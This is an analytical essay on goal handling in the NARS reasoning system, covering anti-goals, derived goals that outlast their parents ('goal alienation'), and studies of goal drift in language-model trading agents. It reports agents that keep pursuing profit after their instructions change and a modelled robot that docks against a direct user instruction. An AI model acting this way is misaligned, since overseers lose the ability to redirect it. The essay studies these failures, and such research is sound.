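Xu derives the paradox from three assumptions. The first is that if $A$ leads to $C$ and the system has $C$ as a goal, it should also have $A$ as a goal. The second is that if $A$ leads to $C$ and the system should avoid $C$, it should also avoid $A$. The third is that avoiding $C$ is the same as having the goal "not $C$". Xu accepts the first two and rejects the third, which he says NARS researchers have often relied on without saying so.

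The third assumption confuses avoiding an outcome with seeking out activities that usually don't lead to it. Most train journeys end without a broken leg, but nobody takes a train in order not to break a leg. People avoid breaking a leg by staying away from things that break legs.

The difference shows up when the goal "not hurt" is written out as a belief about what leads to $D$, the desired state. It could mean either of these:

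$$(\neg\,\text{hurt}) \Rightarrow D \qquad \text{or} \qquad \text{hurt} \Rightarrow (\neg D).$$

On the first reading, the absence of hurt leads to the desired state, so anything that leads to the absence of hurt becomes desirable, including pressing the button. On the second, hurt leads to the opposite of the desired state, so anything that leads to hurt becomes undesirable. The designer meant the second, but the system reasoned with the first. Hahm, Xu and Wang had defined a negative goal in the first way, as an event whose non-occurrence is sufficient for $D$.

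Programmers could not simply switch to the second reading, because the theory had never specified what the negation of $D$ meant.

### Anti-goals and prevention

Xu supplies the missing definition by introducing $\neg D$, the opposite of the desired state. He uses the term "anti-goal" for an event that the system avoids. An anti-goal's strength is its aversion-value, the truth-value of the statement that the event leads to $\neg D$. The system can convert a goal into an anti-goal, or the reverse, by swapping the positive and negative evidence. Anti-goals pass from a result to its causes, as goals do. For example, if pressing leads to hurt and hurt is an anti-goal, then pressing becomes an anti-goal.

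Xu does not rerun the paradox with the new rules, but they give the right result. Believing that pressing leads to no hurt with a frequency of 0.9 is equivalent to believing that it leads to hurt with a frequency of 0.1. Combined with the anti-goal "hurt", this belief gives pressing an aversion-value of (0.1, 0.098), which is about a tenth of a piece of evidence and too little to matter. When the light is on, the other belief makes pressing an anti-goal with much more weight. The system has no strong reason to press in either case, so it does nothing.

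This result depends on which formula the system uses for derived goals. Under the older formula, which sets confidence to $c_1 c_2$, the aversion-value of pressing would be (0.1, 0.98). Swapping the evidence would turn this into a goal of pressing at (0.9, 0.98), with an expectation of 0.89, and the paradox would return. Xu recommends the deduction formula for other reasons and lists it as a separate contribution, but anti-goals would not solve his example without it.

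The new definitions also allow the system to be indifferent to an event. In the idealised logic Xu starts from, every event the system does not desire is an anti-goal. A real NARS has no evidence about how most events affect its goals, so the confidence for these events is zero and the system neither pursues nor avoids them.

Sometimes a system has to act to avoid something. If a machine overheats in hot weather unless someone turns on a fan, refraining from causing overheating is not enough. Xu adds a mental operation called "prevent" for such cases. If overheating is an anti-goal, preventing it is a goal, and the system can look for ways to do so.

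The system counts an action as preventing an event only if it has evidence of what happens both with and without the action. For example, to conclude that a fan prevents overheating, it must have learned that in hot weather the machine overheats when the fan is off and does not when the fan is on. Pressing the button in the paradox doesn't count as preventing harm, because the system isn't hurt when it leaves the button alone. Xu stores this comparison as knowledge attached to the "prevent" operation rather than as a new inference rule, which would affect all the system's reasoning.

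### Four test cases

Xu wrote a minimal system to test the new rules in four situations, each involving the light, the button, and either food or hurt. A run lasts 160 working cycles. In the first 80, the system explores randomly by both pressing and not pressing the button, which is called motor babbling. Hammer and Lofthouse explain that a NARS needs this because it cannot learn what an operation does until it has carried it out. In the last 80 cycles, the system acts on the goal or anti-goal it has derived. Xu adds a point to a score each time food appears and subtracts one each time hurt occurs. The score only measures the results and does not define the system's goals.

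| When the light is on | Input | Derived | Behaviour after exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing brings food | Food is a goal | Pressing is a goal (1.0, 0.80) | Presses |
| Pressing brings hurt | Hurt is an anti-goal | Pressing is an anti-goal (1.0, 0.80) | Does not press |
| Hurt follows unless the system presses | Hurt is an anti-goal | Pressing is a goal (1.0, 0.79) | Presses |
| Food follows unless the system presses | Food is a goal | Pressing is an anti-goal (1.0, 0.79) | Does not press |

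The third case takes the most learning. The system first learns that hurt follows the light, so it expects hurt whenever the light comes on. When it happens to press and no hurt follows, the failed expectation counts as a negative observation. One such observation gives a confidence of only 0.31 to the belief that pressing under the light leads to no hurt, and repetition strengthens that belief. The system must also gather evidence about what happens when it does not press. Once it has both beliefs, it concludes that pressing prevents hurt and derives the goal of pressing.

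The system behaved as Xu predicted in all four cases. In the two food cases, the score kept rising after the exploratory phase. In the two hurt cases, it fell during exploration, when the system made mistakes, and then stayed nearly flat.

The tests show that the new rules are consistent enough to run and produce the right action in each situation Xu designed them for. The same anti-goal, "hurt", leads the system to hold back in one case and to act in another. But every belief in the worked derivations has a frequency of 1.0, so the system never has to weigh a general belief against a conflicting specific one, the kind of conflict that causes the paradox. The tests also include no comparison with the old notation, which would probably have passed some of them. In the third case, for example, a system with the goal "not hurt" and the belief that pressing under the light leads to no hurt would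 also have pressed.

Xu finds some support in human psychology. In a 2012 experiment by Guitart-Masip and colleagues, people learned to act for a reward, and to hold back to avoid a punishment, more easily than they learned the reverse pairings. The reverse pairings are also harder for Xu's system because it has to learn what prevents what. Xu acknowledges that the psychologists explain their finding with a very different mechanism, so the similarity is weak evidence for his own.

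Xu's diagnosis of the fault is better supported than his remedy, because anyone can check the diagnosis by following the derivation, and the remedy has so far worked only in a system with one button. A more demanding test would run the 0.9 and 0.7 beliefs under both notations in a full implementation such as OpenNARS, with several goals competing at once.

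## How a derived goal becomes independent of its source

So far, the robot has wanted to dock because it wanted to be charged and to upload its maps. The goal of docking can remain after those reasons disappear, because NARS gives each derived goal its own priority and lifespan instead of managing it as a subgoal, or part, of the goal it came from. The goal of docking competes for processing time with every other goal, including the goal of being charged, which it may outlast.

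Conventional programs treat intermediate steps differently, as Wang points out in *The self-organization of goals*. A subroutine, a smaller program that does one job and returns the answer, runs only as part of the routine that called it and does not outlive it. For example, a payroll program may call a subroutine to work out someone's tax. If someone cancels the payroll run, the tax calculation stops too. If a user withdrew a NARS's goal of being charged, however, no comparable rule would end its goal of docking.

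Derived goals also count separately towards the system's overall objective. *The Conceptual Design of OpenNARS 3.1.0* (Wang, Hammer and colleagues, 2020) describes this objective as raising a weighted sum of how far the system has achieved each of its tasks, with higher-priority tasks weighted more. Docking therefore adds to the sum even when it doesn't charge the battery.

### Why Wang cuts the tie

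One of Wang's reasons is that it would be very inefficient, if not impossible, for a system with limited resources to remember where every goal came from and take this into account whenever it processes the goal. The robot's short chain from charging to docking would be easy to store, but NARS merges many derivations of the same goal. If ten derivations support a goal, ten support each of its parents, and ten support each of theirs, tracing it back three steps means following 1,000 paths. Some of the goals on those paths may no longer be in memory. In *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, Wang concludes that an AGI cannot keep a complete record of how it derived its goals. The argument against a complete record is convincing, but it is much weaker against a partial one, such as a note of the main parent of each goal the system is about to act on.

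Wang also sees an advantage in keeping a derived goal after its parent becomes inactive, whether the system has achieved the parent, abandoned it or set it aside for a while. The derived goal may still serve other goals or be needed again. For example, a robot whose battery runs down every day would have to derive the goal of docking again each day if it discarded that goal whenever it was fully charged.

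How much work the system saves by keeping a derived goal depends on how hard the goal was to find. Hammer and Lofthouse gave their program the problem of removing a screw without a screwdriver, where the solution was to melt a toothbrush and reshape it into a tool. Their program found the solution within 30 inference steps, while an older version of OpenNARS often needed 100,000 or more. Discarding a goal that took 100,000 steps to find would waste a lot of work, but the robot can rederive the goal of docking in one step if it still believes that docking leads to charging.

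Finally, Wang argues that a system with insufficient knowledge can't be sure from a parent goal's status whether the derived goal is still worth pursuing. This is true, but NARS uses uncertain evidence elsewhere. For example, it treats a failed expectation as evidence against a belief. The rules Wang describes give no weight to the end of a parent goal, but a designer could make NARS treat it as weak evidence against the goals derived from that parent.

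### What counts as goal alienation

Suppose a technician fits the robot with a cable that keeps it charged, so it no longer needs the dock. If the cable fails a month later, the old goal of docking may still be useful, because it can send the robot to a working charger without delay. But if the cable never fails, the robot may still drive to the dock every night and gain nothing, pursuing docking for its own sake. Worse, the dock may have lost power and the drive may pull out the cable. The robot would then have a flat battery because it pursued a goal it had adopted to stay charged.

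Wang defines "goal alienation" as a derived goal becoming an end in itself, so that achieving it has little to do with achieving the parent goal, or even prevents it. The pointless trips and the flat battery fit this definition, but useful persistence alone does not. Wang says that alienation starts with functional autonomy, the psychologist Gordon Allport's term for a motive that persists independently of the motive it first served. In NARS, functional autonomy is the separate processing of derived goals, which makes all three outcomes possible.

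NARS represents input goals and derived goals in the same format, as events with desire-values, and does not label goals as ends or means. The robot can therefore keep docking after the goals that docking served are gone, without any change to the docking goal itself. Docking is then "an end in itself" only in the sense that it no longer serves those goals.

The definition also covers both derived goals that harmlessly become ends and derived goals that obstruct the goals they came from. Showing that the first is common does not show that the second is. Wang argues that obstruction is possible because a system may believe $B$ is a proper step towards $A$ when achieving $B$ actually makes $A$ impossible. That can happen to any planner with a false belief, including one that deletes each subgoal along with its parent. Treating derived goals as independent adds a different danger, because the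 robot may keep pursuing a goal after the reason for it has disappeared, even if all its beliefs are accurate.

### The robot with a cable

Once the cable is in place and the maps are uploaded, neither of the robot's two reasons for docking still applies. Its desire to dock should weaken, because Xu defines the desired state $D$ by the system's current goals. But revision only combines bodies of evidence and has no step that removes evidence whose source has lapsed. The 5.4 pieces of evidence for docking remain until other evidence outweighs them or NARS deletes them.

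A simplified illustration shows how much contrary evidence the robot would need. Assume that NARS keeps all the old evidence and that nothing weakens with time. Assume also that each derivation was independent and contributed 2.7 pieces of evidence, of which 90%, or 2.43, were positive. With $k = 1$, the formula for expectation is equivalent to

$$e = \frac{w^+ + 0.5}{w + 1}.$$

If $x$ pieces of purely negative evidence arrive, they increase the total but not the positive part. The robot pursues docking only if the expectation exceeds 0.8, so it stops when

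$$\frac{w^+ + 0.5}{w + 1 + x} \le 0.8, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad x \ge \frac{w^+ + 0.5}{0.8} - (w + 1).$$

| Independent derivations | Positive evidence | All evidence | Expectation before | Contrary evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.86 | 5.4 | 0.84 | 5.36/0.8 − 6.4 = 0.3 |
| 10 | 24.3 | 27.0 | 0.89 | 24.8/0.8 − 28.0 = 3.0 |
| 28 | 68.04 | 75.6 | 0.89 | 68.54/0.8 − 76.6 = 9.1 |

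The expectation barely rises between two derivations and ten, but the desire becomes ten times harder to overturn. After two derivations, the user's request for quiet kept the robot where it was. After ten, the same request would leave an expectation of 0.82, and the robot would dock despite the noise. After 28, it would dock even if a user directly instructed it not to, with the instruction at its default strength of nine pieces of evidence.

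The robot can't get the contrary evidence from docking having become pointless, because under the deduction formula an action that serves no goal receives no evidence for or against it. The robot needs another goal that docking would harm, such as keeping the room quiet. The goal of being charged could also provide the evidence if the robot knew that driving away would unplug the cable. But if NARS has already deleted that goal, the danger to the battery gives the robot no reason to stay.

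### What OpenNARS keeps and for how long

The illustration assumed that the system forgets nothing, which is too simple for any working NARS. The 2020 design report for OpenNARS 3.1.0 includes several kinds of forgetting. It leaves some choices open but specifies in detail what should happen to a derived goal.

A derived goal first enters a buffer for the system's internal experience, and NARS may then pass it to a second buffer, where it competes with tasks from outside. Each buffer has a time limit, by default twice the period that the system treats as "now". NARS discards expired tasks, so a derived goal can disappear before it has any effect. If the goal reaches memory, NARS keeps it both as a task, for further inference, and as an entry in a desire table.

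In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang explains that a task usually becomes less valuable the longer it has existed, so its priority decays at a rate set by its durability. In the 2020 design, a priority $p$ falls to $p \times d$ over a fixed period, where $d$ is the durability. With a durability of 0.8, a priority of 0.9 would fall to 0.72 after one period and to about 0.10 after ten. Another number, quality, can stop the decay at a low minimum.

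Updating every item's priority in every cycle would take too long, so OpenNARS uses what Wang and colleagues call "lazy forgetting". It lowers an item's priority only when it puts the item back after processing. In theory a goal loses priority as time passes, but in OpenNARS a goal keeps its priority until the system selects and processes it. Wang and colleagues accept this as a rough approximation, which works over the long run because NARS selects high-priority items more often and so lowers their priority more often.

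A derived goal normally starts with lower priority and durability than its parent task, so it gets less attention and loses it sooner. NARS calculates both values by combining those of the parent task and the belief used in the derivation, through a numerical version of "and" that normally gives a result lower than either. Repetition can reverse this, because when the same goal appears again, NARS combines the two priorities through a numerical version of "or", which never gives a result lower than either. With the usual probabilistic formula, two priorities of 0.5 combine to give 0.75.

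Success can also reverse the disadvantage, because NARS lowers a goal's priority as it achieves the goal. It multiplies the priority by $1 - h$, where $h$ is supposed to measure how far the goal has come true. The printed formula for $h$ is the difference between the expectation of the goal and the expectation that it is already true. This can't be right, because the difference is zero when the two match perfectly. Wang and colleagues presumably meant one minus the difference.

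With that correction, the cable greatly changes the robot's priorities. The goal of being charged has an expectation of 0.95, and so does the robot's belief that it is charged. The difference is zero, so $h$ is 1 and NARS multiplies the goal's priority by zero. The goal of docking has an expectation of 0.84, but the robot is away from the dock, and its belief that it is docked has an expectation of only 0.05. The difference is 0.79, so the goal of docking keeps 79% of its priority. Because NARS adjusts each goal's priority by whether that goal itself has come true, its attention shifts from the parent goal to a derived goal that the robot no longer needs.

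The desire table has different rules. It holds several versions of a desire, and after a merger it keeps the original entries alongside the combined one. Wang and colleagues propose to rank entries higher if they have more confidence, favour or oppose the event more clearly, are more recent, or came more directly from input. When the table is full, the system removes the lowest-ranked entry. The ranking does not depend on whether the parent goal still exists, so an old entry for docking can outlast the task it came with, especially if few newer entries are added.

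Wang says in *The self-organization of goals* that the system rewards promising and coherent goals and penalises "exhausting and deviating" ones. The budget rules in the 2020 design do not measure whether a derived goal still helps its parent, so they cannot penalise that kind of deviation. Wang and colleagues also list a mental operation called "hesitate" as unfinished work. It would directly lower the confidence of a desire, which they note the existing processes of revision, forgetting and adjustment for time cannot do.

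### What the record of evidence preserves

The stamp on each desire, also called its evidential base, records only part of the goal's origins.

Suppose the user's request to be charged was input 12, and the robot learned from inputs 3 and 7 that docking leads to charging. The derived goal of docking then has the stamp {3, 7, 12}. If the robot learned from input 5 that clearing the corridor leads to docking, the goal of clearing the corridor has the stamp {3, 5, 7, 12}. This stamp does not show that input 12 was a goal and the others were observations, or that docking came between charging and clearing. Another chain of reasoning from the same four inputs would leave the same stamp. In Hammer and Lofthouse's program, too, the stamp is a set of identifying numbers and nothing more.

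Stamps also have a maximum length. A goal with ten independent derivations, each based on several inputs, is more likely to exceed it than a goal with one, so goals with more evidence are likely to have less complete records of their sources.

Wang writes that one could trace the family tree of a derived task back to the original tasks, but the stamp alone is not enough to do that. An engineer with a complete log of the system's inputs could look up input 12 and find the request to be charged. Wang and colleagues recommend running early versions as a single sequence of operations, so that engineers can repeat a run exactly from the same starting memory and inputs. An engineer could then watch NARS derive the goal again. The robot itself could not recover the derivation this way, and nothing in the 2020 design makes it search its stamps for requests that have lapsed.

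### A version that forgets its goals

OpenNARS for Applications (ONA), the practical version that Hammer and Lofthouse built, departs further from Wang's account. Each concept in ONA stores beliefs and a table of predictive links, such as the link from docking to charging. Hammer and Lofthouse do not list a table of desires among a concept's contents. Goals are events in a queue of fixed size, and their priority decays while they wait and each time the program uses them. Two global settings determine how fast. Without new input, every priority in the queue falls towards zero. Hammer and Lofthouse want this because it leaves the system free to respond to whatever comes next.

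In ONA a derived goal always starts with a lower priority than its parent. The program multiplies the parent's priority by the expectation of the link, the expectation of the new goal and a factor that penalises complicated statements. A goal from a user has a priority of 1. With the values used earlier for the robot, and a factor of 0.5 for a statement with three parts, the goal of docking starts at 1 × 0.86 × 0.79 × 0.5 = 0.34. The goal of clearing the corridor starts at 0.34 × 0.77 × 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.08. When the queue is full, it deletes its lowest-ranked items, so it is most likely to delete goals at the end of a long chain.

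Later versions of the open-source project OpenNARS make it easier for a chain of derived goals to reach an action. According to the release notes, version 0.8.8 treats subgoals as things to achieve as soon as possible. This exempts them from a discount that the program applies when two events are far apart in time, so it can plan further ahead. Version 0.9.1 arranges the goal queue in layers by the number of derivation steps, which divides processing more evenly between short and long chains. The notes up to version 0.9.3, released in April 2025, contain no mention of a table in which desires could accumulate over months.

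ONA also handled opposition to a goal differently, at least for a time. According to the notes for version 0.8.7, support for negative goals that inhibit decisions was in a separate branch of the code. The main version apparently lacked it, so a request for quiet could not have counted against docking as it does in the theory.

ONA can pursue a goal competently without a desire table, the long-term store of desires that Wang's theory describes. In a 24-hour test on the video game Pong, it hit the ball 156.6 times for every miss, compared with 2.5 for an earlier OpenNARS, even though ONA played with a faster ball. This doesn't establish whether long-lived derived goals are useful, because the two programs differ in many other ways and Pong presents the same task over and over.

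ONA still has no rule that deletes a derived goal when its parent lapses, so the robot might make an unnecessary trip to the dock soon after the technician fits the cable. The docking goal would then probably fade from the queue. The link from docking to charging could remain much longer, because ONA keeps concepts according to how often and how recently it has used them. If the cable failed and the user asked the robot to charge, the robot could use that link to derive the docking goal again.

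## Evidence that means become ends in people, animals and machines

Wang supports his claim about derived goals with human psychology, not with measurements of NARS. In *The self-organization of goals*, he writes that what Gordon Allport described in people "can be generalized to all intelligent systems". He gives the example that people now enjoy art, music and games for their own sake, whatever purpose these activities first served. He also says that many of the highest achievers in science, sport and business enjoy the work itself rather than treating it as a way to become rich or famous.

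These examples are plausible, but other explanations also fit them. A violinist who no longer needs the money may still play for company or praise. Playing is then still a means, but to a different end. To show that a means has become an end, a researcher has to remove the purposes it might serve and see whether the person or animal still pursues it.

### Allport and his critics

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Allport (1937) argued against psychologists who traced every adult motive to a few inborn ones. William McDougall, for example, attributed a collector's enthusiasm for bric-a-brac to the parental instinct. Allport agreed that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but denied that they still depend on them. He compared a motive to a tree, which grows from a seed but no longer gets nourishment from it.

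One of his examples is a former sailor who first went to sea to earn a living and still longs for the sea now that he is a wealthy banker. Other examples are closer to Wang's goal alienation, because the surviving motive does harm. A good craftsman cannot bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when careful work costs him money. A businessman who has long been financially secure works for the sake of his plans until he is ill, and sometimes until he is poor again. If he first worked to become secure, his work now obstructs that goal.

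Allport also cited experiments on animals. Rats that had learned a habit only because they were hungry often performed it even after eating their fill. Rats that had learned a long, difficult path to a goal kept using it for a time after learning a short one. In a study by Olson, an experimenter twice put collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, on rats' ears, four days apart. This made the rats scratch and clean themselves. A month after the first application, a microscope showed no trace of irritation, but the rats were still making a very large number of cleaning movements.

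Peter Bertocci published a critique of Allport's theory in 1940, and in 1942 David McClelland offered a different explanation of functional autonomy, as the slow extinction of a learned motive. Extinction is the gradual fading of a learned response after its reward stops. On this view, the sailor learned to love the sea because it brought him a living, and his longing is still fading.

If McClelland was right, the longing should weaken over the years. Allport wrote that it can grow stronger, but he based this on everyday observation and gave no measurements. His animal evidence fits McClelland's account at least as well as his own. The rats used the long path only "for a time", and Allport acknowledged that Olson's experiment did not establish whether the scratching was permanent.

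Two versions of NARS differ in the same way. The lasting desires of the 2020 design resemble Allport's account, while the fading goals of ONA, the practical version, resemble McClelland's.

### Rats that press for food they no longer want

Psychologists later developed a stricter test, called outcome devaluation. An experimenter trains an animal to press a lever for food, then makes the food unattractive, either by letting the animal eat its fill or by making it ill after eating. The animal then gets the lever back, but pressing no longer delivers food, so the animal can't learn during the test that the lever now leads to something unpleasant. If it presses less than before, it must be taking the food's lower value into account, but if it presses as much as ever, it is acting out of habit.

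Christopher Adams used this design in 1982 to study the effect of long training. He rewarded some rats for 100 presses and others for 500, then made some rats in each group ill with an injection after they ate the food. After 100 rewarded presses, rats with an aversion to the food pressed less than rats without one, but after 500, the aversion made no clear difference.

The effect has been much harder to show in people. In 2009, Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty trained volunteers to press buttons for snacks, for one day or three, and then let them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. The volunteers with one day of training then pressed less for that snack, while those with three days did not. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to make people less sensitive to the value of an outcome by training them longer. Two repeated the 2009 experiment,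 two used tasks in which people acted to avoid something unpleasant, and one used a task with rewards.

Because of these failures, the best-controlled evidence for behaviour that outlasts its purpose comes mainly from rats. The failures do not show that people lack habits, because a few days in a laboratory may be too short to form one, and volunteers who know they are in an experiment may pay unusual attention to their actions.

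A rat with a habit of pressing a lever presses when it sees the lever, but a rat with the goal of pressing it would also look for the lever if someone moved it, or learn a new way to reach it. Outcome devaluation does not test whether a rat would do these things. A NARS with a leftover goal of docking would behave like the rat with the goal, because it could derive the goal of clearing boxes that blocked the corridor. Allport's banker might also plan a voyage, but nobody has removed every other reason he might have for going to sea.

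The animal evidence also weakens the connection Wang makes between alienation and intelligence. After long training, Adams's rats kept pressing because they no longer took the value of the food into account, which is a loss of flexibility. Behaviour can evidently outlast its purpose even in an animal that derives no goals, since Allport's own examples include a mollusc that burrows with the tides and keeps up the rhythm for several days in a laboratory without tides.

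### Trading agents with a temporary goal

Researchers have run more direct tests on language-model agents, which are programs trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next and connected to tools that let them act. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025, *Technical Report*) looked for early signs of "intrinsification", in which an AI system adopts an instrumental goal, such as making money, as a permanent objective. This is close to what Wang means by goal alienation.

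Their agent manages a simulated investment fund. Under its written instructions, its goal is to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in, but it must first maximise profit until the fund reaches $5 billion, because a larger fund could make bigger environmental investments. The agent then has to notice that the fund has reached the target, buy only low-emission stocks and sell the polluting ones. No stock serves both goals. The experimenters fix in advance when the fund will reach its target, so the profit phase can last from 2 to 64 steps, each one quarter of trading. They then observe the agent for ten more steps.

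*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent results from this simulation. It swapped the two goals, so that the agent minimised emissions for 16 or 32 steps and then had to maximise profit. The newer models consistently recognised when the first phase was over. After 32 steps, GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini and both versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted little in the next ten steps. Qwen3-235B and both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 drifted noticeably, even though they had identified the correct goal.

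The models that Arike and colleagues tested in 2025 varied more widely:

| Model | Behaviour after the profit phase |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No drift in what it bought in 240 runs, and only slight failure to sell in the hardest conditions |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Almost no drift in what it bought, but sold too few polluting stocks after long profit phases |
| GPT-4o | More drift after longer profit phases, and more than Haiku after 32 or 64 steps |
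| GPT-4o mini | Substantial drift after only 16 steps |

In some of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs, investors and colleagues sent the agent messages in favour of profit. This pressure made the drift worse, and the runs in the other rows did not include it. The two experiments used opposite goals and different scores, so they do not show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 is less reliable than its predecessor, even though it seems to have done worse.

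In both experiments, much of the drift came from agents putting new money into the right stocks but keeping the wrong ones they already held. This may have more to do with leaving a job unfinished than with valuing the old goal. When Arike and colleagues asked GPT-4o to state its goal at the end of one run, it gave the correct goal, identified the mismatch with its holdings and listed stocks to sell. Some of the drift also comes from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini had trouble following its goal perfectly until Menon and colleagues explicitly told it to use the whole budget, including money already invested.

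A few agents came to describe the temporary goal as their own. Without outside pressure, models whose stated goal had changed almost always described a mixture of profit and low emissions, and only GPT-4o mini ever named profit alone. Under pressure, GPT-4o mini stated a goal different from its assigned one in a large majority of runs. Its results are the closest the experiments come to showing a means replacing an end, but it was the weakest of the four models, and some of the changes occurred under pressure from messages that argued for them.

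### Why the agents drift

Arike and colleagues tested whether an agent drifts because its instructions are too far back in the conversation. They replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. The more random replies the conversation contained, the worse the agent did afterwards. They concluded that agents drift mainly because they continue the pattern of their earlier behaviour. They call this evidence only suggestive, since most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

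Menon and colleagues found further support for this explanation by having newer models take over from GPT-4o mini partway through a run. GPT-4o mini completed the temporary phase and ten more steps, and the newer model then had ten steps to correct the portfolio. When the temporary phase had lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently succeeded. The other models had not pursued the temporary goal themselves, so a record of another model's behaviour was enough to affect theirs. The effect was weaker in a second simulation, in which agents put emergency-room patients in order, and only Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover fully after taking over a run that had included a temporary goal.

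Another of their experiments comes closer to withdrawing a parent goal. An agent pursued profit for 15 steps before the experimenters rewrote its original instructions to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Claude that reasons before answering usually switched. However, the agent also received messages in favor of profit during the second phase, so the old goal had some support besides the agent's own history.

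NARS would keep pursuing an old goal for a different reason than the trading agents. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) distinguishes changes that depend on the text in a model's current conversation from changes in its weights, the numbers set by training. Only changes to the weights carry over to a new conversation. The drift in the trading simulation depends on the conversation text, because the experimenters never retrained the models. NARS stores a derived goal explicitly and separately from the inputs that produced it. It also derives the goal itself, whereas the trading agents received both of their goals in writing.

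The trading results therefore show that an agent can keep acting on a temporary goal after it should have stopped, but they are little evidence of how often NARS would do so. They also give little support to the idea that more intelligent systems are more prone to this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the two more capable models in the 2025 experiment, was the least affected by temporary goals. However, both it and GPT-4o drifted more than the two smaller models when their assigned goal was profit, their instructions were weak and messages urged them to cut emissions.

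### Routines that stop working

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) tested whether agents would abandon a routine after it stopped working. Each agent had several groups of tools that could do the same job, such as checking a calendar, but only one group worked at a time. The working group changed without warning, so the agent could discover the change only when its tools failed. After turn 40, the second group to work kept working in some runs, while in others a group that had never worked before replaced it. The table shows the share of turns on which each agent completed its task.

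| Model | Same tools keep working | Only a new group works |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 66% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% |

GPT-5.5 did best partly because it rarely settled on one routine. It often called several groups of tools in the same turn, so it was more likely to include the one that worked. Ye then told the agents to reuse whatever had worked most recently and to switch after a failure. With this instruction, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro always included the working tools after a change to a new group. MiMo V2.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still left them out on about half of the turns.

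Ye's experiment is about attachment to a method, because the agent's goal stays the same while its old tools fail to achieve it. Adams's rats were in the opposite situation. The food had lost its value, but they had no evidence that the lever had stopped working. The robot with the charging cable is more like the rats, because the dock still works but the robot no longer needs it.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes a test that looks more like the robot's situation. An agent moving through a grid needed a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. In another version there was no door, but the useless key still influenced the agent's behaviour. This shows that an agent can respond to an object that usually serves as a means even when the object serves no purpose. It does not show that a goal persisted, because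 the useless key was in a separate version of the task.

A subgoal can also obstruct the main goal when several agents divide the work. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes checking agents that reject answers which already meet the overall goal, because they give too much weight to their own task of admitting only answers beyond doubt. Here the designers assigned the subgoal, and it conflicts with the main goal from the start, so the checkers can go wrong without long experience.

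### A test for NARS

There appears to be no published long-run measurement of goal drift in NARS. Xu's and Brady's runs are far too short to provide one, and the task never changed during ONA's day of Pong. The evidence that derived goals outlast their parent goals in NARS therefore consists of the system's design rules and calculations based on them.

A fairly simple experiment could supply the missing measurement. A simulated robot would start with the goal of being charged and learn that docking achieves it. After 10, 100 or 1,000 charges, the experimenters would withdraw the charging goal and record how often the robot still drove to the dock and how long it kept doing so. NARS has no command for withdrawing a goal, so they would have to stop entering the charging goal and delete it from memory, while leaving the derived goals in place. In separate runs, they could fit the cable instead,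 so that the robot still had the charging goal but had already achieved it.

Docking must serve no other goal in these runs, or the robot might have a good reason to continue docking. The experimenters would also need a log of every derivation to distinguish a leftover desire from one the robot has just derived again. Schulz and Scheuber point out that researchers can compare a machine with an identical copy that has not had the same experience, which is impossible with a person. In this experiment, one copy would keep the charging goal, and another that had never had it would explore the same building to show how often the robot reaches the dock by accident. Each condition would need many runs because NARS selects items partly at random.

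*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that evaluators have no agreed criterion for telling goal drift from acceptable adaptation. The experiment avoids much of this difficulty because docking serves no purpose once the charging goal is gone, so any trips to the dock beyond the accidental rate count as persistence.

If desires accumulate as the theory describes, the trips should continue longer after 1,000 charges than after 10, and the robot should need stronger contrary evidence to stop. In ONA, how fast the queue empties should depend mainly on its decay settings, so additional experience should make much less difference. If the trips ended within a few cycles in every version, derived goals would be independent of their parent goals in principle but would seldom affect what the system does.

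The experimenters could also measure whether persistence is harmful or useful. To test for harm, they would restore the charging goal, set up the cable so that driving to the dock unplugs it, and count how often the robot ran out of power. To test for usefulness, they would disconnect the cable after a delay, ask the robot to charge, and compare it with a copy that had discarded the docking goal along with its parent. If the robot that kept the docking goal reached the dock no sooner than the copy, Wang's argument that keeping derived goals is worthwhile would be much weaker in this case.

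## Whether limited knowledge and resources rule out a fixed top-level goal

In *The self-organization of goals*, Wang calls goal alienation "an inevitable process in any truly intelligent system" and adds that to ban it would be to ban intelligence. This claim covers every possible design, so it needs an argument; an experiment with a charging robot could only measure how long one version of NARS keeps a leftover goal. Wang's argument starts from the limits on knowledge and resources that are part of his definition of intelligence.

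### The steps of the argument

Wang gives the argument in pieces across several works. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. A general-purpose system has finite memory and speed, works in real time and meets problems that nobody foresaw.
2. It cannot achieve a complex goal with a single action, so it derives other goals as means.
3. It derives them through beliefs that summarise its experience, and any of these beliefs may be false.
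4. It cannot remember every derivation, or consider all its goals each time it makes a decision.
5. The goals it acts on can therefore depart from the goals people gave it.

The conclusion could mean only that derived goals sometimes fail to serve the input goal, that goals other than the input goals come to determine most of what the system does, or that no design can keep a top-level goal in control. Friendly AI could still work if derived goals occasionally failed, but not if permanent control were proved impossible.

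False beliefs alone can make derived goals fail. If the robot wrongly believes that it has enough power to clear the corridor, it may run out of power among the boxes, even if it remembers its derivations perfectly. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length design for a machine with benevolent goals, Yudkowsky (2001) had already accepted that factual errors and a failure to foresee side effects can occur in any goal system, and that minds in general have to learn to deal with them.

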